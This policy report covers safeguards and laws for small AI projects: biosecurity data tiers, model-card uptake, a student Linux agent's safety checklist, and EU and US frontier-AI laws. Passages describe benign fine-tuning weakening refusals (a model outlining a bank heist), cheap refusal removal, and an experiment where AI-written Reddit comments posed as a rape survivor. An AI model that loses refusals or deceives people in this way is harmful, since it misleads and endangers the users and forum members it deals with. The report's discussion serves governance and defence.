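*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes restricting data instead of models. The proposal sorts data about pathogens (organisms and viruses that cause disease) into five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4. The paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, which has six of the same authors, gives more detail.

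The vast majority of biological data would be BDL-0, with no restrictions. BDL-1 would cover data from which a model could learn the general patterns of certain viruses, and users would have to register. BDL-2 would cover data on how viruses behave in animals, and users would have to prove their identity. BDL-3 would cover data on how viruses behave in people, and users would need approval for a particular use. BDL-4 would cover data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous, and would add screening in advance.

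For the two highest levels, researchers would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data and get back only results that pass a safety check. OpenSAFELY in England already gives researchers access to health records this way, although not for training large AI models.

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that these controls could make open models safer to publish. Evo 2's protection depends on leaving out certain data and fails if someone adds it back, so it would last longer if that data were hard to get. However, the controls would apply only to newly created data, and nobody can withdraw the virus genomes that are already public. The proposal therefore assumes that new laboratory measurements would be more useful to a dangerous model than existing sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues say this assumption needs testing and acknowledge that the levels of control would need revision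 if models can learn enough from sequences alone.

Restrictions could also slow the response to an epidemic, a concern that a University of Virginia academic raised in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This helps once officials have recognised the outbreak, but data sharing may be most valuable before then.

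### Careers and costs

The same academic, who had served on promotion committees, had made a more basic objection in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026). The academic said it took years to persuade such committees to value open-source software, and most would not value a restricted release as highly. A lab would also have to pay to host the model for years. The academic called the proposal for managed access "a great paper" but doubted that it would catch on in the university labs that build most of the new models.

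Carter and Butchello's case studies support the point about cost. One small organisation expected to spend staff time on checking each user and money on lawyers, whereas US national laboratories already had the computers, lawyers and procedures they needed. Companies can also afford gated services more easily than university groups, which usually depend on temporary grants and doctoral students who later graduate. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI released a biology model called GPT-Rosalind through a programme for approved users, with partners that included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna.

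Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly, and to pay for shared platforms so that labs don't each have to build their own. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund a secure system for the restricted data, with usage fees covering some of the running costs. They also want guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal, because committees that control access to human genetic data can take months. Both plans are sensible, but until someone funds them, a lab that releases a model has to cover these costs itself.

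The effort required also depends on the risk level. A level 2 model needs little more than a registration form, which Hugging Face already lets authors require. The company rushed out the same kind of feature for GPT-4chan. Levels 3 and 4 require human judgement, but Carter and Butchello expect few models to rank that high.

Interviewees warned that foreign scientists might not trust a central platform run by the US government, and that some researchers might not want to identify themselves for fear that their subject would make them a target for funding cuts.

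Neither proposal addresses careers in detail. Carter and Butchello suggest that funders and governments should eventually create incentives, and that a platform could let developers track how much people use their tools. Promotion committees could then choose to count that use as evidence of impact, much as they count citations.

Journals could probably help sooner. *Science* published a study of weaknesses in DNA order screening even though Microsoft and a biosecurity organisation restrict access to some of its data and tools. If more journals published papers with such restrictions, academics who restricted a risky model would at least get credit for the paper.

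## Which safeguards small projects are asked to have, and how many have them

Journals can influence how academics release biology models because academics need to publish papers, but a student who wants to share a chatbot or an agent needs only an account on a website. Several organisations have written guidance for such releases. Most of it is advice, and the few requirements mostly concern forbidden content.

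### Conditions for publishing

GitHub and Hugging Face mainly restrict what people may upload. GitHub's acceptable use policies prohibit using the site to deliver malware or run attacks, although they allow security research that an attacker could also use. They also prohibit projects designed to make fake intimate images of people without their consent. Hugging Face has similar prohibitions. Neither company requires developers to test their software before publishing it.

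Hugging Face doesn't require a model card either. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 765,973 model pages in July 2024 for *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, and 40% had no card. Hugging Face offers a template with sections on bias, risks and limitations, but Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that these sections are optional.

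Conferences ask for a little more. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects papers submitted without a completed checklist. One question is whether the paper describes safeguards, such as access limits or a safety filter, for releasing any model or dataset with a high risk of misuse. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason. The checklist makes teams consider misuse but doesn't require them to add safeguards, and it doesn't apply to people who publish a model without a paper.

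### Advice

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, when they worked at Google. A card should describe a model's uses, its limits and how the developers tested it. Nobody has to approve the card, so its value depends on what the author knows and is willing to write down.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil-society groups, tailors its advice to the release. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) lists research, open-source development and commercial sale as the three purposes for which developers distribute models. A developer picks a model type and a release type on a website and receives a matching selection from 22 guidelines, each with baseline and recommended practices.

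The guidance has a separate category for research releases, which covers models that developers share in a restricted way to demonstrate an idea, with a ban on using them in products. Most student uploads don't fit this category. A student who lets anyone download the weights has made an open-access release, even if the student calls it research in the README. A general chat model fine-tuned on a course catalogue isn't clearly a narrow-purpose model either, because it can still discuss many other subjects. Partnership on AI tells developers to choose the more capable type in doubtful cases.

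Partnership on AI names experts who helped write the guidance, from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from research institutes. None of the named organisations is a small project. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is written mainly for developers of the largest models. Its minimum steps include setting thresholds for unacceptable risk and having a team attack the model to find dangerous abilities.

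The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group for the security of free software, has advice that suits small teams better. Its baseline has three levels, and a project moves up as it gains maintainers and users. At the first level, which applies to every project, the foundation asks maintainers to protect their accounts with a second login step, publish a licence, explain how to report defects and name a security contact. Only maintainers of projects with many regular users have to say when they will stop fixing old versions.

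This baseline covers code and accounts, so a project could meet every item and still publish a model that gives dangerous answers. A model card describes the model but usually not the program that runs it. Someone who publishes an agent with a fine-tuned model needs advice on both the program and the model, and has to find and combine it without help.

### What universities check

University ethics boards are another possible check on academic projects. They review research on people, which under US federal rules means interacting with living people or using identifiable private information about them for research. Fine-tuning a model on public text and uploading it usually involves neither.

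Under the same rules, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. A board may therefore carefully review how a team treats the 30 students who test its agent in a laboratory, but have no say about the thousands of people who download the agent afterwards.

An experiment at the University of Zurich shows how review can fall short even when research clearly involves people. From November 2024, researchers tested how persuasive AI was by using it to write comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over about four months, they posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that an AI had written them. In some comments, the AI pretended to be a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some replies, the researchers also used a language model to guess the other person's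 age, sex, location and politics from earlier posts, in order to tailor the argument.

Before the study began, the university's ethics committee called it exceptionally challenging and told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and fully respect the platform's rules. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. But the committee's opinion was only advisory, and the researchers went ahead. According to the forum's moderators, the team also switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again.

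The researchers replied that they had checked every comment by hand before posting it, and that the experiment couldn't have worked if people had known about it. The manual checks were a real safeguard, which the GPT-4chan bots lacked. The need for secrecy explains the deception, but it didn't give the researchers permission to use a forum whose members had agreed to different rules. Asking the moderators beforehand would have settled whether they could use it, just as Sakana AI asked a workshop's organisers before submitting AI-written papers. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and said its committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities in advance. The team decided not to publish its results.

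If the researchers had instead published a persuasion bot for others to use, without posting any comments themselves, an ethics committee would probably have had nothing to review. Stanford University has tried to fill this gap for some projects by requiring, since 2020, that researchers seeking certain university AI grants describe the risks to society and how they would reduce them before they receive the money. The requirement works because the researchers need the grant, so it doesn't apply to a student who fine-tunes a model at home for $100.

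### How many projects have a useful model card

Researchers have measured uptake mostly by scanning model cards on Hugging Face. Chae and colleagues looked at the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) covered many more ordinary projects in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, which examined 97,940 models with over 100 downloads each. They used a program to convert each model's page into a standard list of facts, then counted the missing facts.

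Two other studies looked more closely at risk. Rao and colleagues searched 461,181 cards for sections on risks, limitations or misuse, and checked whether those sections had any content. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) used a language model to judge the READMEs of 521 fine-tuned versions of one small model. The best-known study, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), uses data from October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and is now mainly useful as history.

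| Study | Data | What the study counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded models, January 2026 | Any model card | 99.6% |
| Chae and colleagues | Same | Safety-specific content | 75.2% |
| Chae and colleagues | Same | A policy on acceptable use | 21.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, 2026 | Limitations | 16.7% |
| Erfan and colleagues | Same | An assessment of safety risks | 9.8% |
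| Han and Takahashi | 521 versions of one small model, 2026 | Any safety aim or measure | 11.5% |
| Rao and colleagues | 461,181 cards, July 2024 | A section on risks | 13.9% |
| Rao and colleagues | Same | A section on risks with real content | 2.1% |
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, October 2022 | A section on limitations | 17.4% |

Nearly all of the most popular models have a card, and most of those cards include something about safety. Only about one in ten ordinary models has a card that does. Part of this difference comes from the methods, because Chae and colleagues searched for keywords, which tends to overcount. They counted 256 of the 500 cards as mentioning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics, but some of those matches were probably incidental.

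The program that Erfan and colleagues used probably undercounts. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which can't be right. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that 12 of 18 popular cards had a section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. The program may have missed some of the other information too. But Han and Takahashi got a similar figure using a different method and sample, so roughly 10% is a reasonable estimate for ordinary projects.

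Readers often learn little from a model card's section on risks. In the study by Rao and colleagues, 52,983 of the 64,116 cards with such a section still contained the template's request to fill it in. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 cards and found that their authors often mentioned safety evaluation and limitations but rarely described them in depth.

In the data from Erfan and colleagues, 49% of models with both a linked research paper and a named dataset stated limitations, compared with 7% of models with neither. This may be because academics are used to writing a limitations section. The comparison is rough, because a model card can also link to somebody else's paper.

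Many authors test their models, so a lack of time or skill doesn't fully explain the missing safety information. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) examined a random sample of 198 model cards for widely downloaded fine-tuned language models in October 2026, and 73% reported evaluation results. Authors mostly measure whether the model got better at its task, since that is why they trained it and why other people want it.

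Adding a model card may also increase a model's downloads. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and weekly downloads then rose moderately compared with similar models. The prospect of more downloads may persuade a student to write a card even if they don't care much about documentation.

All these studies measure what people wrote down. One student may have tested a model carefully without mentioning it, and another may have copied a paragraph about risks from another model's card.

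### Safety information for agents

Agents are harder to count because no single site lists them all. For *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) looked for public information on 67 agents available at the end of 2024 and asked the developers to correct their entries. Academic groups had made 18 of the agents, and companies had made the other 49.

The academics had published code for 16 of their 18 agents, compared with 17 of the 49 company agents. Safety information was rare across all 67 agents. Thirteen had a public safety policy, five had results from the developer's own safety tests, and six had results from outside tests. Casper and colleagues don't split these figures between academics and companies, but they note that most of the formal testing came from a few large companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so academic agents must have had very little.

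The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), has almost no information on small projects. It covers 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Agents qualified if they attracted heavy public interest, such as 20,000 GitHub stars, or had a large or prominent developer. OpenClaw had 200,000 stars by mid-February 2026, but the index had already closed.

The 2025 index is still a useful comparison because it shows that many companies don't meet the standard either. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items. Only 9 agents had documented sandboxing, 18 had a programme for reporting flaws, and 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with all eight kinds, and the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had one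 each. A student who documents a sandbox and gives a security contact would be ahead of many well-funded products on those two points.

### An invented example: two students publish a model and an agent

In this invented example, two students, Mira and Tom, fine-tune a chat model with 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions and answers about Linux. They also write an agent that uses the model to run *shell commands*, the typed instructions that control a computer. A user can ask the agent to free up disk space, and it works out which commands to run. Mira and Tom want to publish both the model and the agent.

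The hours below are rough estimates for two people who can already program. Only the first has a measurement behind it.

| Safeguard | A sufficient version for this project | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended use | A model card with the purpose, the limits and known failures | 1 |
| Refusal test | The same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning | 4 |
| Safe file format | Weights saved as safetensors | 0.25 |
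| Sandbox on by default | Commands run in a container unless the user switches it off | 10 |
| Limited credentials | No passwords or keys within the agent's reach | 2 |
| Contact for flaws | A private reporting channel and a short security file | 0.5 |
| End-of-support notice | A date at the top of the README | 0.25 |
| Total | | 18 |

**Intended use.** In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee took 40 minutes on average to write each detailed card. Mira and Tom will be slower the first time, but they already know their model. They should write advice readers can act on, such as "We trained this on questions about Ubuntu, and its commands for other systems are often wrong." Chae and colleagues complain that many cards offer only general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content. The students should also check that their licence matches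 the card. If they write "research only" on the card but choose the popular Apache licence, the licence lets people use the model for anything.

**Refusal test.** Fine-tuning a model on harmless data, such as questions about Linux, often weakens its refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 138 versions of eight chat models, fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, programming tasks, maths problems and medical questions. In 84 of those versions, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

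One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at first refused to explain how to rob a bank. After brief training on 1,600 examples from the Alpaca dataset, it began its answer with a plan for the heist. When it was trained on the same number of maths problems instead, it still refused. Training on general instructions weakened refusals much more often than training on narrow tasks did. Mira and Tom can't be sure which kind of training data their Linux questions resemble, so they have to measure the effect on refusals.

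They can copy the method of Cao and colleagues, who gave each model 288 harmful requests from two public collections and kept only the first 128 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of each answer. For two models, this comes to 73,728 tokens, which takes about 41 minutes at 30 tokens a second. Reading all 576 answers at ten seconds each takes another hour and a half. The rest of the four hours is for setting up the test and adding a few requests for destructive commands, such as deleting someone's backups, because the model will be running an agent.

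The students have to test the exact file they plan to upload, because a good result from an earlier version is weak evidence about that file. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same training with a different random starting point, compliance typically differed by 5 percentage points, and once by as much as 26.

Suppose the original model complies with 3 of the 288 requests and the new one with 60. Mira and Tom could mix examples of refusals into the training data and try again, or publish the model with both numbers in the model card. Publishing it is defensible because anyone who wants a model without refusals can already get one. The card mainly protects honest users, such as a teacher who might otherwise build a homework helper with the model. Even if the new model complies with none of the requests, its true compliance rate on similar requests could still be about 1%, and the students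 would not know how it responds to jailbreaks.

**File format.** Common training software can save safetensors files directly, so this takes a few minutes.

A **sandbox** limits an agent's usefulness more than any other safeguard on the list, as the students' own example shows. An agent fully confined to a container can't free up space on the user's disk. Running it without the container would let it do so, but one bad command could then delete the user's thesis.

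A better design splits the job between the agent and a separate, simple program. The agent works in a container with no network connection, where it can read the user's files but not change them, and lists the files to delete. The other program shows the user this list and deletes the files after the user agrees. The user makes one decision about a readable list instead of approving every command. Most of the ten hours go into making this work on different computers.

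**Credentials.** An agent that can read a user's files can read saved passwords and keys, so the students should hide the folders where programs usually store them. If a user connects the agent to a hosted model, the part of the program that talks to the model should run outside the container and keep the model's access key there, so that commands inside the container can't read it. The README should tell users that a hosted model's provider will receive whatever the agent reads.

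**Contact.** A project's owner can switch on GitHub's private channel for reporting flaws. Mira and Tom should also add a short file that says whom the software trusts, for example "one user, on that user's own computer". They can't predict how much more time answering reports will take. The Open Source Security Foundation's badge programme expects a first reply within 14 days, which two students can manage during term.

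Mira and Tom will graduate, so they could write that they will fix security flaws until 30 June 2027. After that, they can archive the project on GitHub, which leaves the code available but shows visitors that nobody maintains it. In its baseline, the foundation expects an end-of-support notice only from large projects, but the notice is arguably more useful for students, who are more likely to stop maintaining their projects.

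The agent accounts for 12 of the 18 hours. If the students have only one day, they could spend about six hours publishing the model with its card, test, contact and notice, and hold back the agent until the sandbox works. They could also let ten classmates try the agent for a week. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar staged approach for much larger models, because a developer can still change its plans while access is limited.

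### Which lab steps would be out of proportion

Eighteen hours is a lot for a free project, and such a long list might stop students from publishing at all. Most of it would be pointless for a model that only sorts film reviews. Mira and Tom's list is long because their software can delete a stranger's files.

The students' total is still small by a frontier lab's standards. Anthropic's biology test of Mythos 5.2 had 32 expert participants. If each used the full 16 hours, they spent 512 hours on it, or 28 times the students' total. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for jailbreaks in Fable 5. Nobody would learn anything useful from repeating either exercise on a Linux helper.

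Barrett and colleagues propose that each organisation should take on the tasks for which it has much better information or ability than others in the chain. They had larger developers in mind, but the principle also helps to divide the work here. The company that trained the original model is best placed to test the model's biological knowledge. Only Mira and Tom know what they changed, so they should test that change and the program they built around the model.

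By that principle, they can skip the following:

- expert trials on biological and chemical weapons
- a safety framework with capability thresholds
- paid outside assessors
- training the model for misuse to find its worst case, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss
- a system card of several hundred pages.

Keeping records of how people use their agent, as Anthropic does for its most capable models, would make things worse for Mira and Tom's users. The students would be collecting commands and file names from strangers' computers, with no security staff to protect that data. They also can't enforce a safety filter on a downloaded model, since Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note that users can trivially switch one off. A filter might still be worth including for users who want it.

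Some changes to the project would justify more safety work, even with the same two people and the same small model. If the training data included working attack code or laboratory data on dangerous viruses, the company's tests of the original model would no longer cover what the students' version could do, so the students should ask a specialist before uploading anything. If the agent wrote to people who hadn't agreed to take part, as the Zurich researchers' accounts did, the students would need permission from whoever runs the forum or mailing list.

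A flaw is also easier to fix when it affects 50 users than when it affects 50,000. The students can decide in advance what to do if the agent becomes popular, such as finding a third maintainer once it reaches 1,000 users. OpenClaw's maintainers had to work this out while receiving 12 security reports a day.

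## Which laws reach small projects

Mira and Tom probably have no legal duty to spend those 18 hours. The guidance they follow is voluntary, and most of the new AI laws apply only to developers who use far more computing power or earn far more money. European law comes closest to covering small projects because its rules are broad, though they exempt most free and open-source work. California, New York and Illinois wrote their laws for frontier labs.

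### How much computing a teaching model takes

Several laws sort models by *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

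Take a teaching model with 560 million parameters and 11 billion tokens of training text, which is about the size of nanochat's $100 launch version:

6 × 560,000,000 × 11,000,000,000 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is 37 followed by 18 zeros, but it is tiny by the standards of these laws:

| Training compute | Compared with the teaching model | Cost at the same price per operation | What the number triggers |
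| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1 | $100 | Nothing |
| 10²³ | 2,700 times | $270,000 | EU duties for general-purpose models |
| 10²⁵ | 270,000 times | $27 million | Stricter EU duties, and the pause in a proposed US ban |
| 10²⁶ | 2.7 million times | $270 million | The laws of California, New York and Illinois |

The costs are only a rough guide, since a large training run needs thousands of linked processors and usually involves some failed attempts. Still, a university group with a good grant could pass 10²³ operations, but no student project will get near 10²⁶.

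### The EU AI Act's exemptions

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for *AI systems*, such as a chatbot or agent that someone has built around a model.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts models and systems that people develop and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before release, apart from tests in real-world conditions. A doctoral student can therefore train a model of any size in the lab without falling under the Act. The exemption is much weaker once the student uploads the model for anyone to use, even if the student writes "for research" in the README, because the public will use it for other things.

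A provider's duties under the EU AI Act begin when it places a model on the EU market. The Act counts only models supplied as part of a commercial activity, whether or not they are free. A student's single free upload probably isn't commercial, so it may fall outside the Act. But the Act doesn't clearly define which uploads are commercial, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines lists downloads among the ways of placing a model on the market.

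The Act also exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, do something it prohibits, or fall under its transparency rules, such as the requirement to tell people that they are talking to an AI. The student's chatbot could answer questions about courses as long as it made clear that it was a chatbot. A version that decided which applicants to admit would be high-risk.

### When a model counts as general-purpose

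The Act's rules for models apply to *general-purpose* models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. In its guidelines, the Commission presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images from text or video from text. A model trained with fewer operations can still qualify if it is unusually capable, and a model that does only one job can fall outside the rules even if it exceeds the threshold. The guidelines aren't legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

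The draft set a lower threshold of 10²² operations, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The smallest LLaMA, which the Alpaca team fine-tuned, had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens of text, which took roughly 4 × 10²² operations. It would have counted as general-purpose under the draft but is below the final threshold. The Stack, a technology news site, reported in July 2025 that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the final threshold and another 126 that might be.

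Evo 2, a genome model, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA, so its training took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 20 times the threshold. But it fails the second half of the test because it generates DNA, which isn't on the Commission's list of outputs. A genome model of this size therefore probably has none of the legal duties that a chatbot of the same size would have, although experts worry more about misuse of the genome model.

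A provider of a general-purpose model has to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to developers who build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to meet the two documentation duties or appoint the representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and they can't charge for the model. The law firm Freshfields calls these conditions stringent. The licence must also let people use, change and share the model freely, so a "research only" licence like Alpaca's doesn't qualify. As a result, a team that restricts its model out of caution can end up with more paperwork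 than one that allows any use.

The exemption does not cover models that pose *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model against attacks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

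These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Most small projects modify someone else's model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original amount is unknown, the threshold is generally a third of 10²³ floating-point operations.

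If the company behind Mira and Tom's 8-billion-parameter model trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the training took 7.2 × 10²³ operations. To become providers, the students would have to use a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³ operations, on fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on their 2,000 questions and answers, at 500 tokens each and with three passes through the data, takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. They would have to repeat it about 1.7 million times to reach the threshold. Even then, they would only have to document their own changes and the new training data.

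The rule exempts almost every hobbyist, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computing power, so someone who publishes an "uncensored" copy of a company's model does not count as a provider, even though the company's documentation does not accurately describe how the copy behaves.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

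Another EU regulation, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers security flaws in software and connected devices. It matters more for agents and tools than for models. It defines software as computer code, so it may not apply to model weights alone.

The main duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act fall on manufacturers, who supply a product as part of a commercial activity. Free and open-source software is outside the regulation if its developers don't make money from it. According to the recitals, which explain how to read the regulation, a project can accept donations if it isn't trying to make a profit, and hosting code on a public repository is not in itself a commercial supply. A project can become commercial by selling technical support for more than it costs, or by demanding users' personal data for purposes unrelated to the software's security or operation. People who contribute code to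 somebody else's project don't become responsible for the product.

Many businesses depend on free software that has no manufacturer in this sense, so the regulation creates a role with lighter duties, called an *open-source software steward*. A steward must be a legal person, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to particular open-source products intended for commercial use. Steinberger could not have been one while running OpenClaw alone, but the OpenClaw foundation might qualify.

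A steward must write down and follow a security policy that covers how the project develops software safely and handles flaws. It must cooperate with the authorities if they ask. If it helps develop the software, it must report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting and send a first warning within 24 hours. Authorities can't fine a steward for breaking these rules, which makes volunteers less afraid of the role but also makes the duties easier to neglect.

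Manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws since 11 September 2026. Most other duties, including those in the article on stewards, apply from 11 December 2027.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws have the same two thresholds. A *frontier developer* has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a *large frontier developer* also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws also cover developers elsewhere if people in those states can use their models.

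Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists maximum fines in New York and Illinois of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

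| Law | Takes effect | How it differs from the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | No exemption for universities |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Exempts accredited universities that do academic research |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Requires independent audits every year |

Illinois delays its main requirements. The duty to have a framework and the audits both start on 1 January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

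New York's exemption for universities makes little practical difference so far. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that California's SB 53 has no equivalent exemption, and several Californian universities take in far more than $500 million a year. The compute threshold keeps them outside SB 53. If training became a thousand times cheaper, a university could become a large frontier developer in California but not in New York.

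The laws also don't reach small projects that build on frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies are not frontier developers if they only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. SB 53 similarly defines a frontier developer by the computing it has used or plans to use itself. If a student fine-tunes a very large open-weight model, the original developer's 10²⁶ operations don't count toward the student's total.

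An earlier version of the RAISE Act also covered *distilled* models, which are trained on a larger model's answers, as Alpaca was. Legislators removed them from the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. A distillation rule with no minimum size could eventually have applied to student projects that cost a few hundred dollars.

### Strong models below the threshold

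Compute thresholds are convenient for small projects. Mira and Tom can tell in a minute, without a lawyer or a safety test, that the state laws don't apply to them. But strong models can also fall below the thresholds, because better methods can produce them with less computing. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

This doesn't necessarily exempt Anthropic from the state laws, since a company that has trained even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer. But SB 53 requires a report only for each new frontier model, which excludes any model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, however capable it is. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a less careful company could release an equally strong model without one. A start-up that used better methods and never passed the threshold wouldn't be covered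 by the laws at all.

Lowering the threshold would cover more of these models, but any fixed threshold will miss strong models again as methods improve. A lower threshold would also cover older, weaker models and eventually some academic ones. Testing capabilities directly would measure the right thing, but if every developer had to run the tests to find out whether the law applied, students could no longer find out in a minute.

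The EU's combination of a compute threshold and designation by the Commission is better than either alone. Developers can use compute to work out their likely legal position, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. But designation depends on officials noticing such a model in time, and it can't recall copies of weights that the developer has already published.

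### The proposed ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would go much further. It has not become law. If it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and ban systems with certain warning signs, which it calls precursor characteristics. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. Afterwards, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison,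 and companies could face what *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, calls "the corporate death penalty".

The sponsors argue that it is irresponsible to let AI companies continue when their own leaders admit they could lose control of what they are building. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar objects to voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk, saying that "is not how this works in any other industry". Sanders compared the possible damage to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a pandemic. Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes supporters who work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, one of whom thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path.

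If the danger is that serious, the case for acting before anyone gets hurt is strong. Some critics accept part of that case. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, wants a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, even one lasting several years, may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban by one country that extends to research. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, rejects the whole approach because more capable AI could speed up medicine and science. Casar responded to this kind of worry by saying that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs too.

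The dispute about ordinary research concerns the bill's precursor characteristics. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that the bill lists six and would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of them. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors' press release said that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI, so the article concludes that the bill would outlaw the systems frontier labs have now. It also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

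Reason's argument is about frontier labs, but the bill's wording could also cover small projects, because it depends on what a system can do, not its size. Karpathy's autoresearch automates experiments on language models, and an OpenClaw agent can edit its own instructions. Roll Call lists a system's ability to modify its own functions among the precursors, along with the ability to deceive humans, which even fairly weak chatbots have. Read literally, the bill could make a student a criminal for having a downloaded agent.

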